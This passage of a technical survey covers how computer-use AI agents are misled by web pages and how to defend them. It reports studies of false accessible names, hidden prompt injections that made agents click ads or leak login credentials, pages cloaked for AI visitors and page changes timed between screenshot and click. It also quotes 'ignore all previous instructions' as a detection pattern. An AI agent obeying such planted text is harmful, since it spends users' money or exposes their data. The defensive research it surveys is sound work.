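Honest shops also produce mismatches that break the accessibility rule. Accessibility Insights' *label-content-name-mismatch* gives the example of a "Shop now" link whose accessible name is "Shop our complete line of children's outerwear". In Intopia's *Improving web navigation for speech recognition users*, an "Add to cart" button has the accessible name "Add Lettuce Iceberg each to cart", so that people using screen readers know which product they are adding.

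A false name can also pass the test. An attacker who knows the test could name the checkout button "Preview before you place order", which contains the visible words in the right sequence. Requiring the two texts to be identical would catch this, but would also flag every name with a harmless addition, such as "Next Page in the list".

### Do agents believe the pixels or the structure?

The comparison is useful only if a false name misleads agents. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 735 items from real websites, phone apps and desktop programs. Each item has a screenshot, the matching structural text and a question, with a fixed set of answers, about what a marked control shows.

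In the main test, the researchers kept the screenshot unchanged and replaced one string in the structure with another from the same page. In one item, the screen shows "Reservations" but the edited structure has "Budget Truck". The correct answer is always what the screen shows. Each model also answered from the screenshot alone, to check whether it could read the control.

Their main measure is the Perception-Fusion Gap. Let *C* be the set of items that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. The gap is the share of *C* for which the model gives the false structural value once it receives both inputs:

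gap = (items in *C* answered with the structural value) / (items in *C*)

These are the results for the 120 items with text on web pages.

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Followed the false structure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 71% |
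| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 45% |

Every model could read the screen but often reported the structural text instead. Two people given the same screenshots and structural text for a sample of items followed the structural text only 3% of the time. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, and later ones may do better. Size alone didn't help, since the larger Qwen model's gap was more than twice that of the smaller one.

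The models relied more on the pixels when asked about a control's type, such as whether it was an icon or a switch. On phone screens, five of the seven answered according to the pixels on 80–98% of these questions. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model, and OS-Atlas-7B, which its developers had trained to act on lists of interface elements.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they blanked out the part of the input that spelled the false value, the model returned to the drawn text in 63% of the cases where it had followed the structure, compared with 3% when they blanked out the same amount of other structural text. The error therefore comes largely from copying the false value. When that value is a control's name, comparing visible text with the accessible name checks the same string the model copies.

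### From a wrong belief to a wrong click

In another test, researchers swapped the structural text of two elements, then asked agents to click the element with a given label. Three open models, choosing from a numbered list, clicked the falsely named element in 80–100% of trials. When the structural and visible text matched, they made errors in at most 5% of trials.

The result depended heavily on how the agent specified its click. On phone screens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the false text in 11% of trials when it gave coordinates, 64% when it gave an element's identifier, 90% when it gave a position in the list and 98% when it gave the label itself. Using coordinates did not solve the problem, because the model missed the right control in 43% of trials even without a conflict. When the researchers added a list entry for an element that was not on the screen, the model still tried to click it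 in 84% of trials with coordinates.

Agents rarely recovered from an early mistake. The researchers ran tasks of up to six clicks in which the first screen contained a conflict and every later screen was accurate. In tasks of at least two steps, agents that followed the false text on the first step failed 97–100% of the time. A check that runs only before the final payment may therefore come too late.

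### What the crawl of live sites found

Zhang and colleagues also crawled 38 live websites for mismatches that nobody had planted, and found 225. In 55 cases an `aria-label` differed from the visible text, and in 105 a `title` attribute did. The other 65 were stale values, such as clocks, counters and price tickers that changed between the DOM capture and the screenshot. For the first two kinds, the crawler flagged a control only if neither string contained the other after normalisation, a test close to Label in Name.

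The researchers scored models on the 182 mismatches whose visible text both annotators could confirm. Four open models followed the false structure in 2–5% of the `aria-label` cases, 1–8% of the `title` cases and 38–88% of the stale-value cases.

These results weaken the case for using the comparison as a defence. The label mismatches it would flag on ordinary sites did almost no harm, probably because most were descriptions that no model would confuse with the words on the screen. Stale values did much more harm, but the comparison would miss them because the current text and the current name agree. Catching a stale value requires comparing the page with what the agent received earlier. An attacker's false name would probably be more like the edited strings in the main test, which are plausible alternatives to the real text. The crawl also doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, because it counts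 the mismatches but not the controls that passed.

### The nearest thing to a test of the defence

The same study compared four set-ups on identical tasks with swapped text. The first had no defence. In the second, the agent had instructions to trust the screenshot over the structure. In the third, a model looked at a crop of the chosen element and refused the click unless the crop showed what the agent was looking for. The fourth, which the researchers call a consistency gate, made the same check and, when it failed, searched the other elements for a match. The ranges are for four open models on simple web tasks.

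| Defence | Clicked the falsely named element | Failed to click the right one | Refused to click |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0% |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0% |
| Check the crop and refuse | 22–38% | 96–100% | 59–77% |
| Check the crop and search again | 28–43% | 56–75% | 0% |

The instruction cut the gap from 51% to 5% when GPT-5.4 only had to answer questions, but it did almost nothing for the open models when they had to pick an element from a list with false text. Refusing prevented most wrong clicks but didn't complete the task. Searching again was the only defence that also completed more tasks, and it required about two extra model queries per action.

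Crowded phone screens were harder. Even with the gate, agents clicked the falsely named element in 55–77% of trials, and each action took 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries. The refusing check also blocked legitimate clicks on these screens, which raised the error rate in trials without a conflict to as much as 48%.

These defences use a model to compare the picture of a control with the agent's goal. Comparing visible text with the accessible name takes less computation, but nobody appears to have published its detection rate against hostile pages or its false-alarm rate in an agent that people use every day.

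### Why the tree can't be taken on trust

Whoever writes a page's HTML also writes most of its accessibility tree. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, used this control to attack an agent that ran on Llama-3.1-8B and received each page as an accessibility tree. They used an optimisation program to find strings of text that made the model produce a particular action, such as clicking an advertisement, whatever the user had asked for. The strings can be hidden from people, for example in transparent type, and still appear in the tree.

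The strings made the agent take the attacker's action at least 83% of the time on copies of five real websites, each tested with 200 different user requests. Another string, meant to work on any login page, made the agent leak the username, the password or both on six of eleven pages that the researchers had not used to develop it. Each string was made for one model, and the strings failed when Johnson and colleagues tried them on two others, which limits the attack in practice.

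An attacker can influence what agents click without using an optimised string. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), no agent clicked an advertisement whose "Order Now" button existed only as part of the image. When the researchers added a description of the ad as off-screen text, agents clicked in nine or ten of every ten runs. When they put the description in ARIA attributes, agents clicked in anywhere from none to all of the ten runs, depending on the model.

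Comparing visible text with the accessible name would miss most of the attacks on the five websites, because the text that steers the agent can be anywhere on the page and the control the agent clicks may have an accurate name.

### Removing text that people can't see

A related defence removes text that people can't see from a page before the agent reads it. Ordinary text extraction ignores the page's styling, so it can pass hidden text to the model. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) put six instructions for AI assistants on a fake council page about bin collections. Four reached the model as ordinary page text. Three of those were invisible to people, and a filter could have removed them. The fourth was a visible note, which such a filter would leave in. The model ignored all four, but Saxton doesn't rely on that and also uses controls outside the model to block risky actions.

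*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes a method that could be used for such a filter, although the researchers use it to study how sites treat AI visitors. Their program checks the size, position and background contrast of each piece of text on the displayed page. It also checks whether the browser counts the text as visible, whether something clips it and whether the page hides it from screen readers.

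A filter needs all of these tests because prompt injections are hidden in several ways. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports on a collection of 15,387 real injections and sorts the hidden ones by technique. Only 281 used the standard styles for hiding an element, while 2,397 used low contrast, 1,860 used overlapping elements and 1,358 used tiny type.

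A defence can use character recognition instead of listing every trick. PhantomLint, a tool for finding hidden prompts in documents, first searches the text for suspicious phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", then runs character recognition on that part of the page to check whether the phrase is visible. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, reports that the tool found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that had them and raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 conference papers. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray found many of those documents by searching for phrases like the ones the tool searches for. The tool took 44 to 68 seconds per document on average, which is too slow for an agent that opens a new page every few seconds. It would also miss a button with the false name "See delivery options", because those words aren't suspicious.

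### What the filter removes wrongly

Much hidden text is legitimate. Developers often place text off-screen for screen reader users, as with the product name in the lettuce button. An agent without this text sees a page of identical "Add to cart" buttons. Text in a closed menu or further down the page is also invisible at first, but the agent may need it to navigate.

Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. People can usually still read text somewhat below that threshold. This did little harm in the study, because they had already confirmed that the text was a prompt injection. But a filter with the same threshold would delete pale grey text from many legitimate pages, including the small print about delivery costs and renewals that an agent ought to read.

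Hidden text on its own is weak evidence of an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, code submissions and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 3.4% contained hidden text, but some kinds of hidden marker there are part of normal use rather than instructions to an agent. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up web pages to answer questions, recommends removing hidden text but warns that the system may then miss relevant passages.

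Reducing a page to plain text can also make models more likely to obey injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed them in up to 8% of trials with plain text, but in 0.2–1.1% when the page kept its structure. The structure helps a model recognise that an instruction comes from an odd place, so a filter should delete the hidden parts and keep the rest of the markup.

### How many alerts would be real?

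Hostile pages are rare, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents visit 100,000 pages, 10 of which are hostile, and the check detects 90% of the hostile pages and wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones. It would then catch 9 hostile pages and wrongly flag about 3,000 honest ones.

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.03 ≈ 3,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 / 3,009 ≈ 0.3%

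Only about one alert in 334 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the check would have to wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate page in 11,000. PhantomLint's false-positive rate on conference papers, about 0.09%, would still produce about 92 false alerts for every 9 real ones.

The share of web pages that are hostile is unknown. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses in their main web archive, or about 0.8 per 100,000. At that rate, only about one alert in 4,000 would be real. Their figure is a minimum because they searched for known phrases. It counts instructions to AI systems, many of them meant to keep data collectors away, and does not measure how common false button names are.

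How much these false alarms matter depends on how the agent responds to them. Users would not tolerate 3,000 needless questions, but taking 3,000 extra screenshots over 100,000 pages would add little work. A mismatch should therefore prompt the agent to look again, and should stop the task only if the click would spend money or send personal data. Checking only the control the agent is about to click, instead of the whole page, would also reduce the number of alerts.

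### What passes the test

The comparison can't detect deception when the visible text and the accessible name are false in the same way. A dishonest shop could use "See delivery options" as both the visible text and the accessible name of a button that places the order. The click would go ahead because the two match.

Automated accessibility checkers have the same limitation. Fathallah, Hernández and Staab (2025) point out in *AccessGuru* that these tools can confirm that an image has a description but can't tell whether the description is right. They also found buttons whose labels don't match what the buttons do, which they had to look for by hand because the standard tools miss them.

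The test still makes an attack harder to hide. A shop could otherwise give a button an accurate label for customers and a false accessible name for agents, and nobody looking at the page would notice. To pass the test with a false name, the shop has to show the same false words on the screen, where customers and regulators can see them. A site can get around this by sending AI visitors a different page from the one people receive. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* used test pages of this kind, with paragraphs removed, replaced or added only for AI visitors. The visible text and accessible names on such a page can match completely, so someone has to compare the agent's copy with the one an ordinary browser gets to expose the deception.

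### Labels written for agents

Some AI companies want websites to add more of the labels that this defence is designed to check. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ* advised site owners to add descriptive ARIA roles and labels so that the agent in its Atlas browser could understand their pages. OpenAI has since retired Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), but the accessibility tree remains important to other agents. According to SitePoint's *This metrics tool terrifies bad developers*, Microsoft's Playwright MCP, a widely known tool for connecting models to a browser, supplies accessibility snapshots instead of screenshots. An agent that receives only these snapshots has no image to check the names against, so the program running the agent would have to take a screenshot.

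Accessibility specialists criticised the advice. Roselli (2025) subtitled *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* "Making the Web Worse". A post on HTML5 Accessibility objected that the advice implies the agent can't understand ordinary HTML, and that OpenAI offered no guidance on using HTML well.

The advice also creates a security problem. A label that only software reads is easy to get wrong because most visitors never see it. Site owners may also be tempted to fill it with sales talk aimed at agents, which screen reader users would then have to listen to. Each harmless label that differs from the visible text also adds a false alarm, which makes deceptive labels harder to pick out.

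W3C's guidance on Label in Name advises developers to avoid `aria-label`, or use it carefully, when a control already has visible text. An ordinary HTML button takes its accessible name from the text between its tags, so people, screen readers and agents all get the same label. Developers can keep `aria-label` for icons and other controls without text, where the comparison can't be made and a model has to judge the picture.

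## How can software check that a click will land on the right control?

Comparing a button's visible text with its accessible name helps only if the program checks the right button. When an agent clicks a point on the screen, the control drawn there may not be the one that receives the click. A pixel–DOM consistency check tests whether they are the same element. Browser makers were working on this problem long before computer-use agents existed, because the mismatch can be used to trick people too.

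### Clickjacking and the picture comparison

In clickjacking, a page tricks a person into clicking something hidden or disguised. *Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) describes a page that offers a free iPad and places an invisible Facebook "Like" button over the button for claiming it. Anyone who tries to claim the iPad tells their friends that they like the attacker's site. A page can also cover only part of a control. If it hides the recipient and amount in a PayPal checkout but leaves the "Pay" button visible, the customer clicks the real button with a false idea of what they are paying for.

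Many sites refuse to appear in a frame, which is a window onto one site inside another site's page. This stops an attacker from placing the site's buttons invisibly on a hostile page. But a Like button can't use this defence, because it has to work in frames on other people's sites. ClearClick, part of the NoScript extension for Firefox, instead compared a picture of the clicked object as it appeared on the page with a picture of the same object drawn by itself. It treated every frame from another site as a possible target, so it raised false alarms on some honest sites and asked the user about each one.

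Huang and colleagues kept the comparison but let each site mark its own sensitive elements. Their system, InContext, checks every click on a marked element:

1. The browser takes a screenshot through the operating system and cuts out the area of the element.
2. It draws the element alone on a blank surface.
3. It compares the two pictures and cancels the click if they differ.

The browser redraws the second picture for each click, so the check also works on content that changes, such as a checkout total. Huang and colleagues rejected the simpler method of reading the page's style rules to see whether something covers the element, because attackers can get around it in several ways. Their prototype added about 12 milliseconds to a click on a Like button and 31 to a click in a PayPal checkout.

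There is little evidence for the picture comparison itself. The user study had 2,064 participants, but it tested fake cursors and buttons that appear under the pointer at the last moment, so it gives no detection rate for the comparison. In one test, a fake cursor led 43% of participants to grant access to their webcam. Freezing the screen around the sensitive element whenever the real pointer came within 20 pixels cut this to 4%, about the same as with no attack. The fake-cursor results matter less for agents that click by coordinates, which don't need to follow a cursor on the screen.

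InContext also assumes that the page around a button is hostile but the button's owner is honest and has marked it as sensitive. A dishonest shop controls both the button and whatever covers it, so it has no reason to mark anything. The program that runs an agent could instead compare pictures at every click, but that would probably cause the same false alarms as ClearClick.

### Is the element really visible?

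Chrome and Edge have a built-in visibility check, IntersectionObserver v2. *Intent to Implement* says the check's main purpose is to prevent fraud, such as a publisher laying an invisible pay-per-click advertisement over a cat video. A script in the advertisement can ask the browser to watch an element, and the browser reports a value called `isVisible`.

*Trust is good, observation is best*, a web.dev guide for web developers, explains that this value is true only if the browser can guarantee that nothing covers any part of the element and that no visual effect hides or changes it. Even an opacity of 0.99, which nobody would notice, makes it false. To save time, browsers also calculate with simple rectangles instead of checking every pixel. A true value is therefore strong evidence that the element is visible, but a false value is often caused by just a fade or a filter.

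The calculation takes a lot of processing, so the browser reports changes at most once every 100 milliseconds. The sample code on web.dev counts a click on an advertisement only if the whole frame has been visible for at least 800 milliseconds. Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists support in Chrome since April 2019 and in Edge since January 2020, but none in Firefox or Safari, and MDN still marks the feature as experimental. The limited support is a serious problem for a website but a small one for an agent's developer, who can usually choose the browser.

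The feature has another gap that matters more for agents. According to a comment in a browser test on Searchfox, a source-code search site, a covering element with zero opacity should not affect the target's visibility. If a fully transparent element covers the "Place order" button, the browser can correctly report that the button is visible while the cover receives the click.

### Asking the browser what is at a point

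Hit testing finds the element that would receive a click. In a web page, the function `document.elementFromPoint` takes a pair of coordinates and returns the topmost element there. For the checkout button at (912, 640), the check takes three lines:

```js
const target = document.getElementById("place-order");
const hit = document.elementFromPoint(912, 640);
const matches = target.contains(hit);
```

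The last line also accepts elements inside the button, such as an icon, because clicking them presses the button too. If a transparent element covers the button, `hit` is that element, `matches` is false, and the program withholds the click.

This check needs no model, and a page can't affect the result just by drawing something misleading. It has some practical limits:

- The page's own scripts can replace `elementFromPoint` with a version that gives false results. A safer program asks through the browser's debugging interface instead of running code among the page's scripts.
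- If the point is inside a frame from another site, a script on the outer page can identify the frame but not the control inside it.
- A spreadsheet or design tool drawn on a canvas is a single element, so every click in it gives the same result.
- If the program shrinks screenshots before it sends them to the model, it has to convert the model's coordinates back to the browser's scale.

The result also holds only for the moment of the test, since the page can still change before the click arrives.

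The program needs to be told which element the agent meant to click. The agent can identify it with a reference such as `ref_7`, but not with coordinates alone. Suppose a shop draws an opaque picture of a "See delivery options" button over the real "Place order" button and sets the picture to let clicks through. If the agent clicks the picture by coordinates, the hit test returns "Place order", but the program has no intended element to compare it with. It can still check whether the "Place order" button is visible. Here the browser reports that it isn't, because the picture covers it.

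Even the two checks together can miss a cover. An empty element with no background is invisible to a person, but it has no opacity setting, filter or covering object that would make the browser report it as hidden. Comparing labels helps here if the program reads the label from the screenshot, because the screenshot shows "Place order" at that point while the empty element has no accessible name.

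Hit tests also fail on pages that aren't deceptive. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count pop-ups that cover a control among the everyday conditions that agents have to cope with. Such a failure is hardly a false alarm, because the click would have landed on the pop-up. The program can return an error and let the agent look again, which takes one extra step.

These checks don't establish that whoever clicks has understood what is on the screen. *Clickjacking Revisited* presents five attacks on human perception that completely bypassed a proposed web standard based on InContext's approach, with success rates between 20% and 99%.

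### Asking a second model

A browser can report that a cookie notice is visible and will receive the click, but it can't determine whether the notice belongs to the site or is a fake in an advertisement. A second model, used as a verifier, might be able to. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested two such verifiers on an agent whose plan comes from a model that never sees the page. A separate perception model looks at the screen and supplies the coordinates for each step, and the verifiers check its answers.

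The DOM Consistency verifier gives another model the DOM, the proposed coordinates and the original instruction. If the instruction is to accept cookies and the coordinates fall inside a part of the DOM labelled "Advertisement", the model should flag the click. In Multi-Modal Consensus, a model from a different vendor checks whether the screenshot, the instruction and the perception model's answer are consistent. In the tests, the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B supplied the coordinates, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the DOM and GPT-5 checked the screenshot. A flag from a verifier stops the run and returns a record of it to the user.

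| Verifier | Fake cookie notices flagged | Honest tasks with a false alarm | Model costs for the 17 honest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $5.40 |
| DOM Consistency | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | $11.57 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | $18.37 |

The costs cover five attempts at each task, and the last row also includes a DOM check. Each verifier faced a different kind of advertisement, so the detection figures don't show which verifier is better. The figures are also very uncertain, since six catches in ten trials would be consistent with a true detection rate between about 26% and 88%.

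The verifiers raised false alarms in 3 of the 8 browser tasks, even though Foerster and colleagues had instructed them to look only for false content in advertisements. Nearly all the false alarms were about genuine cookie notices. A broader instruction would cover more kinds of deception but would raise the false-alarm rate further. The researchers also found that an attacker can defeat both verifiers.

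A simpler measure sometimes worked without a verifier. When the plan specified a button, rather than anything that looked like a cookie notice, the fake notice in a simple image advertisement failed because such an advertisement can't contain a real button.

### Judging the picture and the reason separately

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, propose a smaller and faster check. In security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. A visual confused deputy is an agent that has permission to click but is wrong about what it is clicking. If *e*_perceived is the element the agent means to click and *e*_actual is the element at those coordinates on the real display, the failure occurs when

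*e*_perceived ≠ *e*_actual.

The definition covers ordinary misreadings as well as attacks. In the researchers' demonstration, malicious software between the screen and the model swaps the pictures of two buttons. The model would then see "Acknowledge Alert" where the real screen has "Admin: Reset Credentials".

The defence runs outside the agent and checks each click through two channels. The image channel crops a 100-by-100-pixel square around the click point and compares it with reference pictures of dangerous and safe buttons. The text channel compares the agent's stated reason for the click with sample descriptions, such as "permanently delete all files from the system" and "save the current document to disk".

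Each channel turns its input into a list of 384 numbers, or vector, so that similar inputs point in similar directions. Let *v* be that vector, *D* the dangerous examples and *S* the safe ones. The channel blocks the click if the closest dangerous example is nearer than the closest safe one:

max cos(*v*, *d*) for *d* in *D* > max cos(*v*, *s*) for *s* in *S*

The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Either channel can block the click on its own. Running both takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, far less than a model needs to choose a click.

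The main test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional programs. For each screenshot, Liu and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones. The system blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks (its recall), missing about 98 of 780. It allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks (its specificity), blocking about 29 of 260.

The image channel alone caught 83.1% of the wrong clicks. The text channel caught another 34 and reportedly added no false blocks. That is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, in which the text channel misclassified 24.2% of the correct clicks. The appendix contrasts pictures of real controls with "random crops" of the screen. If the simulated wrong clicks landed in arbitrary places, they were probably easier to recognise than clicks on a neighbouring button.

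The image channel fails when safe and dangerous buttons look alike. In a test with plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", it caught none of the 10 dangerous clicks. The text channel judged all 20 clicks correctly, but the stated reasons for the clicks made this easy. One reason was "Sending stolen API keys to external server", and a deceived agent is unlikely to describe its action that way.

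Another test recreated 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful desktop tasks. The system blocked all 7 harmful clicks and 2 of the 6 safe ones. The researchers acknowledge that only one of the seven was a real mismatch between the agent's intention and its target, a click on "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". The other six were clicks on dangerous-looking buttons that the agent had meant to press. The two safe clicks it blocked were on "Send" and "Trash" buttons that look the same whether the action is harmful or not.

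The reference examples also have to come from the setting where the agent works. When Liu and colleagues classified the instructions in OS-Harm using examples from the same benchmark, they caught 96% of the harmful ones and allowed 98% of the harmless ones. With examples from InjecAgent, a different benchmark, the classifier allowed none of the harmless instructions. Adding more examples doesn't always help. In an earlier version that averaged over all the examples, doubling the number of text descriptions reduced the safe clicks allowed from 3 of 6 to 1 of 6. Someone therefore has to collect and test examples for each deployment.

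### What 88.8% specificity means for a whole task

A system with 88.8% specificity blocks 11.2% of correct clicks. If its errors are independent, the chance that a task of 20 correct clicks finishes without a false block is

0.888²⁰ ≈ 0.093,

or about 9%. The average task would have 20 × 0.112 ≈ 2.2 false blocks. For 90% of such tasks to run without interruption, specificity would have to be about 99.5%.

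The errors probably cluster. The image channel's accuracy was 98% in Photoshop but only 75% in Blender, Premiere and PowerPoint, where many small toolbar icons look alike. Users of those three programs might be interrupted far more often than average, and the same icon might cause an interruption every time.

The test also contained three wrong clicks for every correct one, whereas a useful agent clicks correctly most of the time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks and 50 of them are wrong. At the measured rates, the system would block about 44 wrong clicks and 106 correct ones, so fewer than a third of its blocks would be justified. If it checks only clicks that pay, send or delete, and a task has two of them, the chance of no false block rises to 79%. But a program that works only with coordinates must first identify those clicks, for example with a hit test.

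### When the check repeats the agent's mistake

High recall on simulated errors doesn't guarantee high recall on a page built to deceive. The chance that a wrong click gets through is

P(the agent chooses wrongly) × P(the check misses it, given that the agent chose wrongly).

If an agent chooses wrongly in 10% of clicks and the check misses 12.6% of those errors, as the two-channel system did in its main test, about 1.3% of all clicks are wrong and get through. But the check may miss a larger share of the errors an agent actually makes, because the pages that fool an agent are those where the wrong control looks right, and a check that works from the same picture may well accept it too. If the check missed 80% of those errors, 8% of all clicks would be wrong and get through.

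Both channels, for example, would pass a click on a button that places an order but is labelled "See delivery options". The text channel would classify the agent's stated reason, "open the delivery options", as harmless, and the image channel would receive a picture of an ordinary blue button. DUDE's evaluator, which also works from the screenshot, has the same weakness.

The classifier also has to capture the real display itself. In the attack with the swapped buttons, a classifier that received its screenshot from the compromised software would get a picture of "Acknowledge Alert" too.

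Using a model from another vendor gives only partial independence. Foerster and colleagues did so because of evidence that images tuned to fool one model seldom fool a very different one, but this may not hold for decoys that simply look plausible. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added harmless-looking icons to screenshots. The success rate differed by only about one percentage point depending on which of two models they had used to choose the icons.

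A check that reads the DOM avoids mistakes in reading pixels, but it still relies on the site owner being honest. Hit testing is the most independent of the agent, because it relies on neither a model's reading of the screen nor the page's description of itself. But it only identifies which element will receive the click. A falsely labelled button therefore passes, because it is the element the agent meant to click.

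## What if the page changes between the screenshot and the click?

A hit test can't protect a click from page changes that happen between the test and the click. A banner can still slide over the "Place order" button, or the total can rise from $40 to $90 when the user's limit is $50. Both changes meet Jiang and colleagues' condition for a vulnerability, because the same action now refers to a different element or value.

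*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) traced a clickjacking attack to the gap between the screenshot and the click. The agent planned its action from a screenshot, and the page could have changed before it acted.

### How long is the gap?

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured the delay between the screenshot and the click on ten OSWorld tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 controlling an Ubuntu desktop. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A program needs only tens of milliseconds to draw a new window, so an attacker has plenty of time to change the screen before the click.

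Most of the gap is the model's thinking time, so a faster model would shorten it, but the age of the screenshot that supplies the click's coordinates also matters. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had an agent click a balloon that drifted across the screen. The agent hit it in every trial when the screen waited for the model, and in none when the balloon kept moving, although the click arrived before the deadline. They then kept all the timings the same and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. The click always missed when they used the first screenshot and always hit when they used the latest. A benchmark that pauses the screen while the agent thinks therefore can't detect this failure.

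### Why not freeze the page?

Browsers have no standard way for an outside program to pause a page while the program decides what to do. Jiang and colleagues explain that a page runs on its own scripts, timers and network responses, and that the browser handles the agent's clicks like any others. On a desktop, a freeze would have to stop every program that can draw on the screen.

Freezing the page wouldn't freeze the shop either. The airline can still raise the fare on its server, and a one-time password still expires.

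Operating systems have a similar problem with files, because another program can replace a file between checking its permissions and opening it. One solution is to open the file once and keep using that handle instead of looking up the name again. An agent that clicks an element by its reference, such as `ref_7`, does something similar, because the reference stays with that element even if the layout moves. However, the price next to the element can still change before the click.

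### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, DynWeb, to test how much this matters. It has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule, and the researchers added five real sites: eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases. Three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) select elements, and the other seven click at coordinates.

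| What changes | Examples | Agents that select elements | Agents that click at coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (5 cases) | A subscription pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves on | Failed in none | Failed in all |
| Data (7 cases) | A fare rises from $500 to $700; an item sells out | Failed in all | Failed in all |
| Expiry (2 cases) | A one-time password or CAPTCHA times out | Failed in all | Failed in all |

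How an agent acts mattered more than what it reads. Midscene receives the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed when the layout changed, as agents that work from screenshots did. An agent that selects elements usually gets an error if its target disappears, instead of clicking something else.

Selecting elements didn't help with prices. In the fare case, the user wants the ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The agent reads $500 and decides to buy, but the fare rises to $700 before the click. The agent still selects the right "buy" button, and the next page doesn't display the new fare, so it can't notice the change there either.

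Some of these failures are more serious than others. In the Yahoo Finance case, the agent fails if Apple's share price moves before it reports it, but a person reading out a price that changes every few seconds would have the same trouble. An expired password is mostly a nuisance, although an agent that keeps retrying can lock the user out. The layout and purchase cases are better evidence of danger, but the researchers built those pages and timed them to change between the screenshot and the click. The results therefore show that the agents had no protection, but not how often they would need it on ordinary sites.

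The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on check-to-use gaps in agents. One is the study by Jiang and colleagues. The other covers agents that use software tools, and combining its three defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

### Watching the DOM while the agent thinks

The defence that Jiang and colleagues propose leaves the page running and records what changes:

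1. When the agent receives its observation, the program attaches two observers that browsers already provide. A MutationObserver records added or removed elements, changed text and changes to certain attributes. A ResizeObserver records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. Both keep recording while the model chooses its action.
3. Immediately before the action, the program looks at the records.
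4. If there are none, the action goes ahead. If there are any, the program drops the action and alerts the user.

The program monitors attributes including an element's class, its link address, whether it is disabled or hidden, and its accessibility labels. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. It also monitors frames from the same site, but not frames from other sites. An animated advertisement in an outside frame therefore doesn't trigger an alert, but a payment form there could also change undetected.

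The researchers added the defence to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent, which had failed in all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. With the defence, the agent failed in none of the cases. Warning the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because it still acted on an old observation. The monitoring added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

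These results are less impressive than they look, because all 14 cases contained a change, so a program that refused every click would also have had no failures. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate or the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished with the defence on. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses. The model takes 5 to 15 seconds to think, so on a page like Yahoo Finance, where a price changes every few seconds, the rule would probably block almost every action. Each block also produces an alert, and users may stop reading the alerts if nearly all of them are false alarms.

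### The last 0.13 seconds

The check and the click are still separate commands. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between them, compared with a planning time of around 10 seconds, so the defence makes the gap roughly 77 times shorter.

They also worked out an attacker's chance of hitting what remains. Suppose that the planning time is equally likely to be anything from *a* to *b* seconds, that the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, and that the page changes once, at a moment the attacker picks in advance. If *w* is shorter than *b* − *a*, the attacker's best chance of success is

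*w* / (*b* − *a*).

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The attack succeeded less often in practice, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page always changed after 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds. A change that comes too early sets off the alarm, and one that comes too late doesn't affect the click.

Both attackers relied on a timer, and Jiang and colleagues argue that a page can't detect when the check takes place. But many agents move the pointer to a button before pressing it, and a page's scripts can detect the pointer's arrival. An attacker could use that arrival to trigger the change, without estimating the planning time. The stress test didn't include this attack.

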